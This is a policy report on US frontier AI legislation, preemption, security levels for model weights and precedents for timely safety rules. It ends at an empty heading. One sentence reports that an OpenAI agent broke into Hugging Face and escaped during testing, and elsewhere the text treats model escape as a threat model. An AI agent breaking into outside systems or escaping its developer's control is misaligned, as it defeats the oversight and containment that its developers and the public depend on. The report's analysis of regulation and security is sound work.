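California's legislature went much further in 2024 when it passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics feared a fixed threshold for deciding which models to cover would become obsolete, so the law might cover routine models and miss smaller ones with dangerous abilities. Partly because of that controversy, later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability.

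Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, such as an accident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The law therefore covers some unreleased models, which the EU's rules may not cover.

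However, the law prescribes no particular standards for a framework and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they deal with the risks, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. Developers must then follow what they have written, but no official routinely checks that they do. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law firm ZwillGen puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with $500 million, the level at which the heaviest duties begin. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough".

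Advocates wanted compulsory audits in both California and New York, but neither final law included them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. Lobbying may well have mattered, but Newsom's earlier veto also gave legislators a reason to leave out anything he might reject again.

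There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency should come first because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) of how to carry out SB 53, adds that the law can produce evidence for better rules later. But ten months after the law took effect, they were still discussing which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. California's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so outsiders still know little about how well developers are complying.

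### New York in 2027 and Illinois in 2028

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The March 2026 amendments removed the ban and made the law similar to California's.

Illinois restored the audit requirement with Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to National Law Review. The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but not whether that framework is strong enough. The developer then publishes a redacted summary and gives the full report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

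| Measure | Main duties | What happened | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rule | Quarterly reports, including results of safety tests | Never adopted | Proposed September 2024 |
| California SB 1047 | Yearly outside audits | Never adopted | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days | In force, without audits | January 2026 |
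| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Weakened, then dated for later | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, first stage | Yearly company disclosures; no false statements about catastrophic risk | Dated for later | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, second stage | Framework; yearly audits; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Dated for later | January 2028 |
| Utah HB 286 | Public safety plan; incident reports within 15 days | Never adopted | Died in 2026 |

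Auditors need time to recruit staff and decide what to examine, so a distant compliance date is not in itself a delay. But Congress, a court or the Illinois legislature could stop the state's audits during the almost year and a half before the first one takes place. Railways won more time for train control two months before their deadline, and a court suspended the silica rule for coal mines three days before the mines had to comply.

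Illinois's ban on false statements starts a year before the state requires developers to have a framework. The ban should still be useful during that year because developers already publish frameworks for California. A company that misrepresented how it was following one could face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation.

### A White House letter to Utah

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, wrote Utah's HB 286. Besides the duties in the table, it would have required child-protection plans for popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*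 (2026). The bill then died in the senate.

The letter's date and blunt terms are strong evidence that outside pressure stopped the measure. But the pressure came from the federal government, and it is unclear whether any company had asked for the letter. Fiefia's position on AI does not seem to have hurt him with Republican voters. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the party's primary with 69.5% of the vote.

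### Attempts to override state laws

Preemption is the displacement of state laws by a federal law on the same subject. In 2025 Republican senators added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so he used it to create a Justice Department task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

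The administration was slow to carry out its own order. Mondaq's *The Curious Case Of Executive Order 14365's Impact On AI Regulation* (2026) found that after the first deadline, 11 March, the Commerce Department had not identified the onerous state laws and the Federal Trade Commission had not issued a required policy statement. The task force existed, but nobody had yet challenged a state AI law. In June the order had still not displaced the states' approach, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), updated in August, treated a challenge to the frontier laws as a future possibility.

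The threat may still have discouraged some states. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 29 states that had passed AI laws by 1 July, down from 39 a year earlier, although ten of the other states had not finished their legislative sessions. The number of laws fell only from 121 to 109. More of the new laws dealt with subjects the order had exempted, such as child safety.

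Differences in broadband funding are weak evidence that the money at stake kept states from passing AI laws. States without a new AI law had an average of $921 million in funding, compared with $742 million for the rest, but one large state, California, accounted for that pattern. Brennen calculated that the difference would reverse once California passed a law, which he expected it to do.

### The case for one national standard

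The strongest argument for preemption is that a company selling the same model in 50 states should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says experience with other digital technologies shows that such a patchwork is costly and confusing. At a conference covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, said that states might define AI products differently and that the cost of keeping up would fall hardest on smaller businesses. He said some might withdraw from a state altogether.

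CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, including rules on hiring and chatbots, so it is weak evidence of what the frontier laws cost.

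The argument about small businesses does not apply to the frontier laws either. They cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and they place their heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in revenue. MultiState describes the definitions and requirements in the three states as nearly identical. Where they differ, a developer can usually follow the strictest version everywhere, for instance by reporting every incident within the 72 hours Illinois allows. OpenAI has endorsed this use of matching state laws to create a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

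But matching laws could diverge as more states act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that seemingly minor disagreements over definitions and scope can obstruct legislation. The federal government also has more expertise in biological weapons and cyberattacks than any state. Even Fiefia told the conference that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep control of matters such as children's safety and fraud.

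The effect of preempting state laws therefore depends largely on what would replace them. The 2025 moratorium contained no federal safety duties, so it would have removed the states' rules without replacing them. A federal law with its own audits would mostly change who enforces them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts narrow preemption if the federal law includes such audits. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

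Schruers also raised the more practical problem that legislators have to decide what an auditor should measure and against which standard. He suggested turning to bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. This is sensible, since NHTSA once could not keep its deadline for automatic car restraints because the crash-test dummies were loosely specified. But relying on standards bodies could also become a reason to postpone audits, just as late standards became a reason to postpone the EU's rules for high-risk AI.

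### Voluntary federal reviews

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release a new model, Mythos, to the public because it was so good at hacking. The White House responded by preparing an order under which developers could voluntarily share models with the government up to 90 days before release. The order carried no penalties. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, describes how David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, relayed Silicon Valley's objections by telephone hours before the planned signing on 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony, and Trump said the next morning that the order would get in the way of America's lead over China.

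The evidence that lobbying changed this decision is unusually good, because the president had been ready to sign until the call. But the delay was short, and Trump signed an order on voluntary reviews of frontier models on 1 June, the day before OpenAI published the policy blueprint that *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses. Neither this order nor the one he had put off would have required developers to do anything.

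The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists the accord among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards. A company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, though a voluntary promise can still produce safety equipment, as it did when American reactor owners installed hardened vents after 1989.

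Some members of Congress want compulsory checks before release. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about a frontier model before deploying it. The bill has not become law. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objects that the department could end up nationalising the technology, which would discourage companies from advancing it. The think tank Third Way also favours compulsory vetting, but its *Check Before Launch* warns that the federal centre for testing AI is short of staff and money. Unless Congress fixed that, compulsory testing could leave models waiting to be tested.

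### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The most developed federal proposal began as a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake". His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the idea.

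In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the largest developers would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety practices were adequate, while independent checks on the next tier would only test whether those developers complied with a framework of their choice. The review of the largest developers would go beyond Illinois' audits, which test only compliance. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

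In exchange, the bill barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan announced a rewrite that would let any state law more protective than the federal one survive. Illinois could then keep its audits if they were stricter in some respect. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte, her partner on the bill, had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

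Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. The developer could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

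Safety advocates attacked the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft set no standards or licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

The advocates also objected that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could suspend the model first. A developer that can keep using its model until a court rules gains from delay. A hearing would protect companies from an official who misused the power, but a model that had escaped its developer's control could do great harm before a judge ruled.

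Anthropic conceded within days that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and told legislators that it would rewrite that part.

### Who lobbied for what

Technology companies disagree about what they want from AI laws. CCIA, a trade group, opposed a Connecticut AI bill at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it. The law's provisions on frontier AI cover internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, and are narrower than those in Illinois' law. But the Illinois law had support from both industry and safety advocates.

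Sacks has accused Anthropic of using safety as "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". He meant capture in George Stigler's sense of rules that keep out competitors. But the state laws place their heaviest duties on the largest developers, so they would be a poor way to exclude small rivals. Rules requiring expensive audits of every developer would fit the accusation better.

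Companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections through super PACs, which may raise unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which opposes state-by-state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group's first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

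The sums alone do not show what effect the money had. When Leading the Future started, the Senate had already rejected the moratorium and the New York legislature had passed the RAISE Act. The later amendments to that act fit what the industry wanted, but Hochul may also have preferred to match California's law.

### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed by early January will expire, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would then have to reintroduce it.

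A majority is not enough if the president objects, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to keep legislation modest. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted and every Democrat supported a bill, it would still need

290 − 259 = 31 Republicans in the House

67 − 56 = 11 Republicans in the Senate

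Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so even a bill that Trump was willing to sign would usually need Republican votes. Some Republicans have sponsored frontier AI bills, but supporting a bill is easier than voting to override a veto by a president of one's own party.

At the December conference, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. States may act sooner, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments. In Utah, which Republicans control, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in 2027. Legislators there are considering whether to require audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

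## Cybersecurity mandates and the protection of AI model weights

Computer security is less durable than a backup camera, which usually keeps working after the car leaves the factory. Attackers keep finding new weaknesses, so a company that met a requirement last year may be easy to break into now. Companies also rarely disclose how well protected they are, partly because the details would help attackers. Both problems make it hard to tell whether a security measure is in place. American regulators faced them in water systems, pipelines and other infrastructure before legislators wrote security duties for AI developers.

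### Water systems

In March 2023 the EPA told states to check the cybersecurity of the equipment that controls pumps and valves at drinking-water utilities. States already inspected these utilities every three years, and the EPA said existing regulations required them to cover cybersecurity too, either in the inspection or in an equivalent check. Because the EPA presented this requirement as an interpretation of those regulations, it did not go through a rulemaking.

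Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, arguing that the instruction was really a new rule and that EPA had skipped the required public comment. Two associations of water utilities asked for a stay, which the Eighth Circuit granted on 12 July. EPA withdrew the instruction on 11 October. Fox (2023), in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, gave the lawsuit as the reason and encouraged states to do the checks voluntarily.

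The utilities had opposed the idea before EPA issued it. NACWA's *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023) describes a 25 January letter in which national water associations called the approach ineffective and burdensome. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), one of the two associations that went to court, argued that state inspectors lacked the expertise and that the inspections' public notices could expose a utility's weaknesses to attackers. Both objections were reasonable. But NACWA, which represents wastewater utilities, had similar concerns about EPA's other idea, putting cybersecurity into wastewater permits, so the disagreement was not only about who should inspect.

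A month after the withdrawal, a group linked to Iran hacked a Pennsylvania water system, and workers had to stop pumping at one station and run the system by hand. EPA's instruction might well not have prevented the attack, since inspectors would have needed three years to reach every utility. Hinchman (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, told Congress for GAO that efforts to secure the country's nearly 170,000 water and wastewater systems were still voluntary. By then, EPA had reviewed its legal powers and found significant limits on what it could require of wastewater systems and small drinking-water systems, so even a proper rulemaking might not be enough for them without a new law.

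### Reporting cyberattacks

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022. It requires companies in fields such as energy, health care and transport to report a serious cyberattack within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. The duty does not start until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule.

The Act gave CISA until 15 March 2024 to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The agency published its proposal a few weeks late, in April 2024, and then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It also missed its own targets of May and September 2026. CISA sent the rule to OIRA for White House review on 1 October, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates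 Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

Companies had complained that the proposal covered too many firms, would cost them too much and overlapped with other reporting duties. The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away* (2026) reports that officials planned to adjust the rulemaking after these complaints. A lapse in funding also made CISA postpone public meetings from March and April 2026 to June, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). The postponement accounts for about three months of a delay that had reached 13 months by November. The industry's objections probably explain more of the delay, although answering them was part of CISA's job.

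The delay also makes it hard to tell how large the problem is. Hinchman noted that nobody knew the full extent of attacks on water systems because national reporting requirements were still being developed.

### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

In May 2021 criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline Company with ransomware, which locks computers until their owner pays. The attack disrupted the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast for six days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport screening, issued its first binding directive on 27 May, less than three weeks after the attack.

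TSA could move this fast because the law, quoted in its *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E*, lets it issue emergency security directives without public comment or the usual cost-benefit analysis. A directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it.

The May directive required operators to report cyberattacks within 12 hours, appoint a security coordinator and look for gaps in their defences. A second, in July 2021, prescribed specific defences and a yearly design review by an outside party. Operators sent TSA more than 380 requests to comply in other ways, according to JPT's *TSA Eases Pipeline Cybersecurity Rules Issued After Colonial Hack* (2022). Some of their complaints were technical, such as one SecurityWeek (2022) describes about a rule to reset passwords quickly on all industrial systems, which is much harder on equipment that runs a pipeline than on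 office computers.

TSA changed the deadlines for installing software updates in December 2021 and doubled the reporting window to 24 hours in May 2022. In July 2022 it replaced most of the prescribed defences with four outcomes that operators had to achieve. One was that a pipeline's controls had to keep working safely even if hackers got into the office network. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023) explains that each operator had to write a plan for achieving these outcomes, get TSA's approval for it and carry it out.

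The revision gave the industry much of what it asked for, but the 24-hour window matched the one for railways and airlines, and TSA kept the power to reject a weak plan. Operators were under binding requirements the whole time, unlike the companies waiting for CISA's rule. But four years later the measure still rested on temporary directives, though TSA had said it intended to write permanent rules. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) describes a version that took effect in May 2025.

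### Why stolen weights cannot be recalled

A developer cannot recall copied model weights the way Toyota can recall a car with a faulty camera. Anyone who has the weights can make more copies and run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor its use or cut off access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief could remove the model's safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version widely.

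Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. RAND (2024), a research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, citing reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral.

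Delay in securing model weights does more harm than delay in installing most safety equipment. A filter that a reactor owner installs ten years late still protects the neighbours from then on, but if a developer improves its security after a theft, it protects only its later models.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The lowest level stops only amateurs, as a speaker explains in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights.

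| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Outsiders using common methods | Few copies of the weights, all monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
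| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

Limiting how fast data can leave works because the weights of a frontier model are so large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out at most one megabyte a second, a thief needs

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

to copy it, which gives guards time to notice. A chatbot's answers are only text, so customers might not be affected. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this measure, however. Some thought it very useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

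The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

A developer that falls short of RAND's SL5 is late with an endorsed measure only if a regulator or a law has called for that level. RAND is not a regulator, and its levels do not specify how much security a developer should have.

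### Publishing a plan, following it and meeting a standard

A law can require a developer to publish a security plan, follow that plan, or meet an external standard. A developer with a weak plan can fully comply with the first two requirements and still leave its model weights easy to steal.

The American state laws require developers to write a plan and follow it. In Illinois, the safety framework must cover cybersecurity protections for model weights, according to National Law Review. California's law, the model for New York's and Illinois's, similarly requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. None of the three laws sets a minimum level of protection.

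| Instrument | Duty on security | Outside check | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Keep the most capable models secure; the Code gives the detail | AI Office can demand information and evaluate models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | No routine check | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | No compulsory audit | January 2027 |
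| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework and follow it | Yearly audit of whether the developer follows it | January 2028 |

The EU goes further than the states, because the AI Act requires the most capable models to actually be secure. Under the Code, though, a developer sets its own security goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a government, which roughly matches the attackers in RAND's SL3. The AI Office must still judge whether the developer's measures are adequate for that goal.

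*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends a fixed standard, under which developers protect unreleased weights with a published set of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), such as those for high-impact government systems. An auditor can check each control on such a list and compare companies. But a detailed list can include requirements that do not suit the equipment, as the pipeline directives showed, and it becomes outdated as attackers improve. RAND expected its own advice on AI-specific defences to change rapidly.

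Under TSA's 2022 revision, pipeline operators choose their own methods, but the government sets the outcomes and has to approve the plan. The state AI laws lack this compromise. Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their safety practices while officials verify what the companies claim. For security, officials would have no minimum standard to check those claims against.

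A developer can also lower its own standard. Illinois will require developers to review their frameworks yearly and publish any material change within 30 days. The public would learn that a company had narrowed its promises, but the law would allow this if the new framework still covered the required subjects.

Publishing a detailed account of a company's defences would help attackers, and the water associations made a similar argument about inspection notices. The public will see only redacted summaries of the Illinois audits, so it will have to rely on the auditor and the state to notice poor security.

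### What developers have reached

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published voluntary frameworks that tie security and other safety requirements to a model's abilities. RAND warned that such commitments work only if outsiders share an understanding of how a company's measures translate into actual security. A company that writes its own commitments can also postpone or relax them, at least where no law requires it to have a framework.

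Little public evidence shows which security level any developer has reached. The speaker in *Security* could give only her own estimate, because developers' levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". She also said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which would not meet even SL2's limits on copies. The AI Office reportedly found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient, and the Illinois audits will not measure developers against RAND's levels.

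Security staff from leading developers are at least helping to prepare for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, written with advice from OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others. The task force behind it wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Advising on the draft does not commit the advisers' companies to pursuing SL5, or mean that the advisers endorse the whole draft.

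### Why strong security takes years

The draft aims to stop attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years to spend. This requires hardware that developers cannot yet buy. AI chips would have to keep the weights encrypted except inside the chip, so that someone who took over the host computer could not read them. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and that commercial designs do not account for physical attacks. New security features take chipmakers years to develop, and a developer has to ask for them while the chip is still being designed.

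Secure facilities would also take time to build, because the draft calls for them to be modelled on those where the US government handles secret intelligence, with shielding to stop electronic signals from leaking out. Staff with the most sensitive access would need thorough vetting, which private companies may be unable to do well enough without the government's help.

The rules could also slow research. Under the draft, the weights would sit in an enclave within a single building, and anything too large for its restricted connection would have to leave on encrypted disks. Training one model across several data centres requires exchanging huge amounts of data between them, so it might become impossible. The draft lists this problem as unsolved and includes a request for ideas.

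Even if the weights were protected, the know-how behind a model could still be stolen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can sometimes pass it on in a short conversation. A rival with enough computing power could use it to train a similar model without taking any weights.

The reasons are commercial as well as technical. RAND found that the most controversial measures in SL4 and SL5 were those that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration. For example, some experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. A developer that accepts such limits may fall behind competitors that do not.

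Developers have a strong motive to protect their model weights, which are their most valuable asset. But like reactor owners, they would not bear all of the harm from a failure, so they may still spend too little on security. Competition also discourages them from starting early on measures that might never be required. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level (SL5). Without such preparation, a law that required SL5 at short notice would probably have its deadline extended, because developers could truthfully say that the necessary chips and buildings did not exist.

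## What has made safety measures arrive sooner, and whether it fits frontier AI

The strongest protection for model weights has to wait for chips and buildings that do not exist yet. But many of the late measures in nuclear power, car making and workplace health needed nothing new, and a few comparable measures arrived within a year or two. In those cases, officials usually had direct power over the firms, or the law made delay expensive for someone who could end it. American regulators have little direct power over AI developers.

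### Orders after a disaster

On 12 March 2012, the day it first ordered hardened vents, the NRC also issued order EA-12-049. The order required reactor owners to be able to keep fuel cool through a disaster worse than their plants were designed for, largely with portable pumps and generators. Owners had until the end of 2016 at the latest to comply. They had a head start because the industry had already begun buying such equipment under its own programme, FLEX.

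The NRC moved faster by letting the owners decide much of how to comply, with guidance written by their trade group. Satorius recorded that NRC staff changed their accident simulations to match the owners' choice to open the wetwell vent early in a long power failure instead of waiting until core damage was imminent. The staff also counted the portable equipment when they reassessed vent filters. That was reasonable, but it meant the NRC judged the filters, a stricter proposal, by what they would add to a measure the industry had helped to design.

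Reinforced cockpit doors arrived even faster. In January 2002, four months after hijackers took over four airliners, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to fit doors that could resist intruders and gunfire by April 2003. But reinforced doors could also keep pilots out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked out his captain and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The door had an emergency entry code, but someone inside could block it.

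Both agencies could act quickly because the firms needed their permission to operate and the equipment was simple. No American agency licenses AI developers. The closest equivalent is the EU's AI Office, which can order changes to models on the European market. An order to run a particular test before release could take effect within weeks, since developers already run similar tests, but an order to reach RAND's highest security level would take longer.

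### Groundings and licences

After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA had airlines revise their instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on its software. A second one crashed on 10 March 2019. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after many other countries had done so, and let it fly again in November 2020.

The repair still took 20 months, even though Boeing was losing billions of dollars, but grounding the planes kept passengers from being exposed to the fault during that time. The delay that mattered most for safety was the four and a half months between the crashes, when the default was to keep flying.

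A developer can "ground" a model that runs on its own computers by switching off access, unless it has published the model's weights or lost control of them.

Licensing makes the no-flight default permanent. Suppose a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue has to wait three months for approval of a new model. If all of its revenue depended on that model, the wait would cost

$500 million × 3/12 = $125 million

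The true figure would be lower because the developer would still earn money from older models, but it could far exceed the $1 million maximum penalty for a violation of California's law. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to finish its safety tests early.

It would also have a strong reason to lobby for an easier test or an exemption, like the one Boeing won from the crew-alerting requirement. Licensing has other drawbacks too. If qualified evaluators are scarce, safe models are delayed along with dangerous ones. Officials may also become too cautious, because the public is more likely to blame them for approving a harmful product than for holding back a useful one. And a licence to release a model doesn't control how the company uses it internally. For example, the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face escaped during testing.

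Even without licensing, a testing rule for new AI models could cover most of the frontier within a year or so, as long as legislators did not exempt minor updates. Developers replace their leading models much more often than drivers replace their cars. NHTSA expected old cars without cameras to stay on the road until about 2054.

### Deadlines for regulators

A legislature can also set a deadline for an agency to issue a rule. Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* found that such deadlines speed up American agencies only modestly. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* gives the study's main figures. Rulemakings took an average of 511 days. About 8% had a statutory deadline, which shortened them by roughly 100 days, but agencies met the deadline only 27% of the time. Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025) reports from the same study that agencies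 finished an average of 386 days late, or 508 days late for significant actions.

A deadline can therefore speed up an agency even if the agency misses it. But the deadline may not account for all of the 100 days, because Congress may set deadlines for the subjects it cares most about and then keep pressing the agency in other ways.

Deadlines also help people sue over delays. Without a deadline, a court usually weighs how long the agency has taken against its other work and the interests at stake, and the results vary widely. The Congressional Research Service cites a court that found five months too long on a public-health matter and other rulings that accepted delays of up to five years. If an agency has missed a legal deadline, some courts order it to act without weighing anything else, though they cannot tell it what the rule should say.

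Deadlines can have drawbacks. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies with deadlines were more likely to issue interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has considered public comments. Deadlines also draw staff away from other rules, and Gersen and O'Connell warn that decisions may be worse, though their evidence on quality is much weaker than their evidence on timing. Congress can also ask for too much. Wu points to the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which called for more than 400 rules. Agencies had written 224 of them by May 2023.

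Wu proposes rewarding agencies for speed instead of punishing them for delay. If an agency met its deadline, courts would review its rule less strictly or not at all. Gersen and O'Connell thought some courts already did something like this, but Wu searched 103 federal appeals cases and found only two that suggested they did.

This reward could suit a small, overworked AI testing office. But Wu says it may never be appropriate when Congress and the agency strongly disagree about the goal. If Congress passed an AI testing law that the president disliked, his officials could issue a weak rule on time and shield it from challenge.

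### A ban that takes effect automatically

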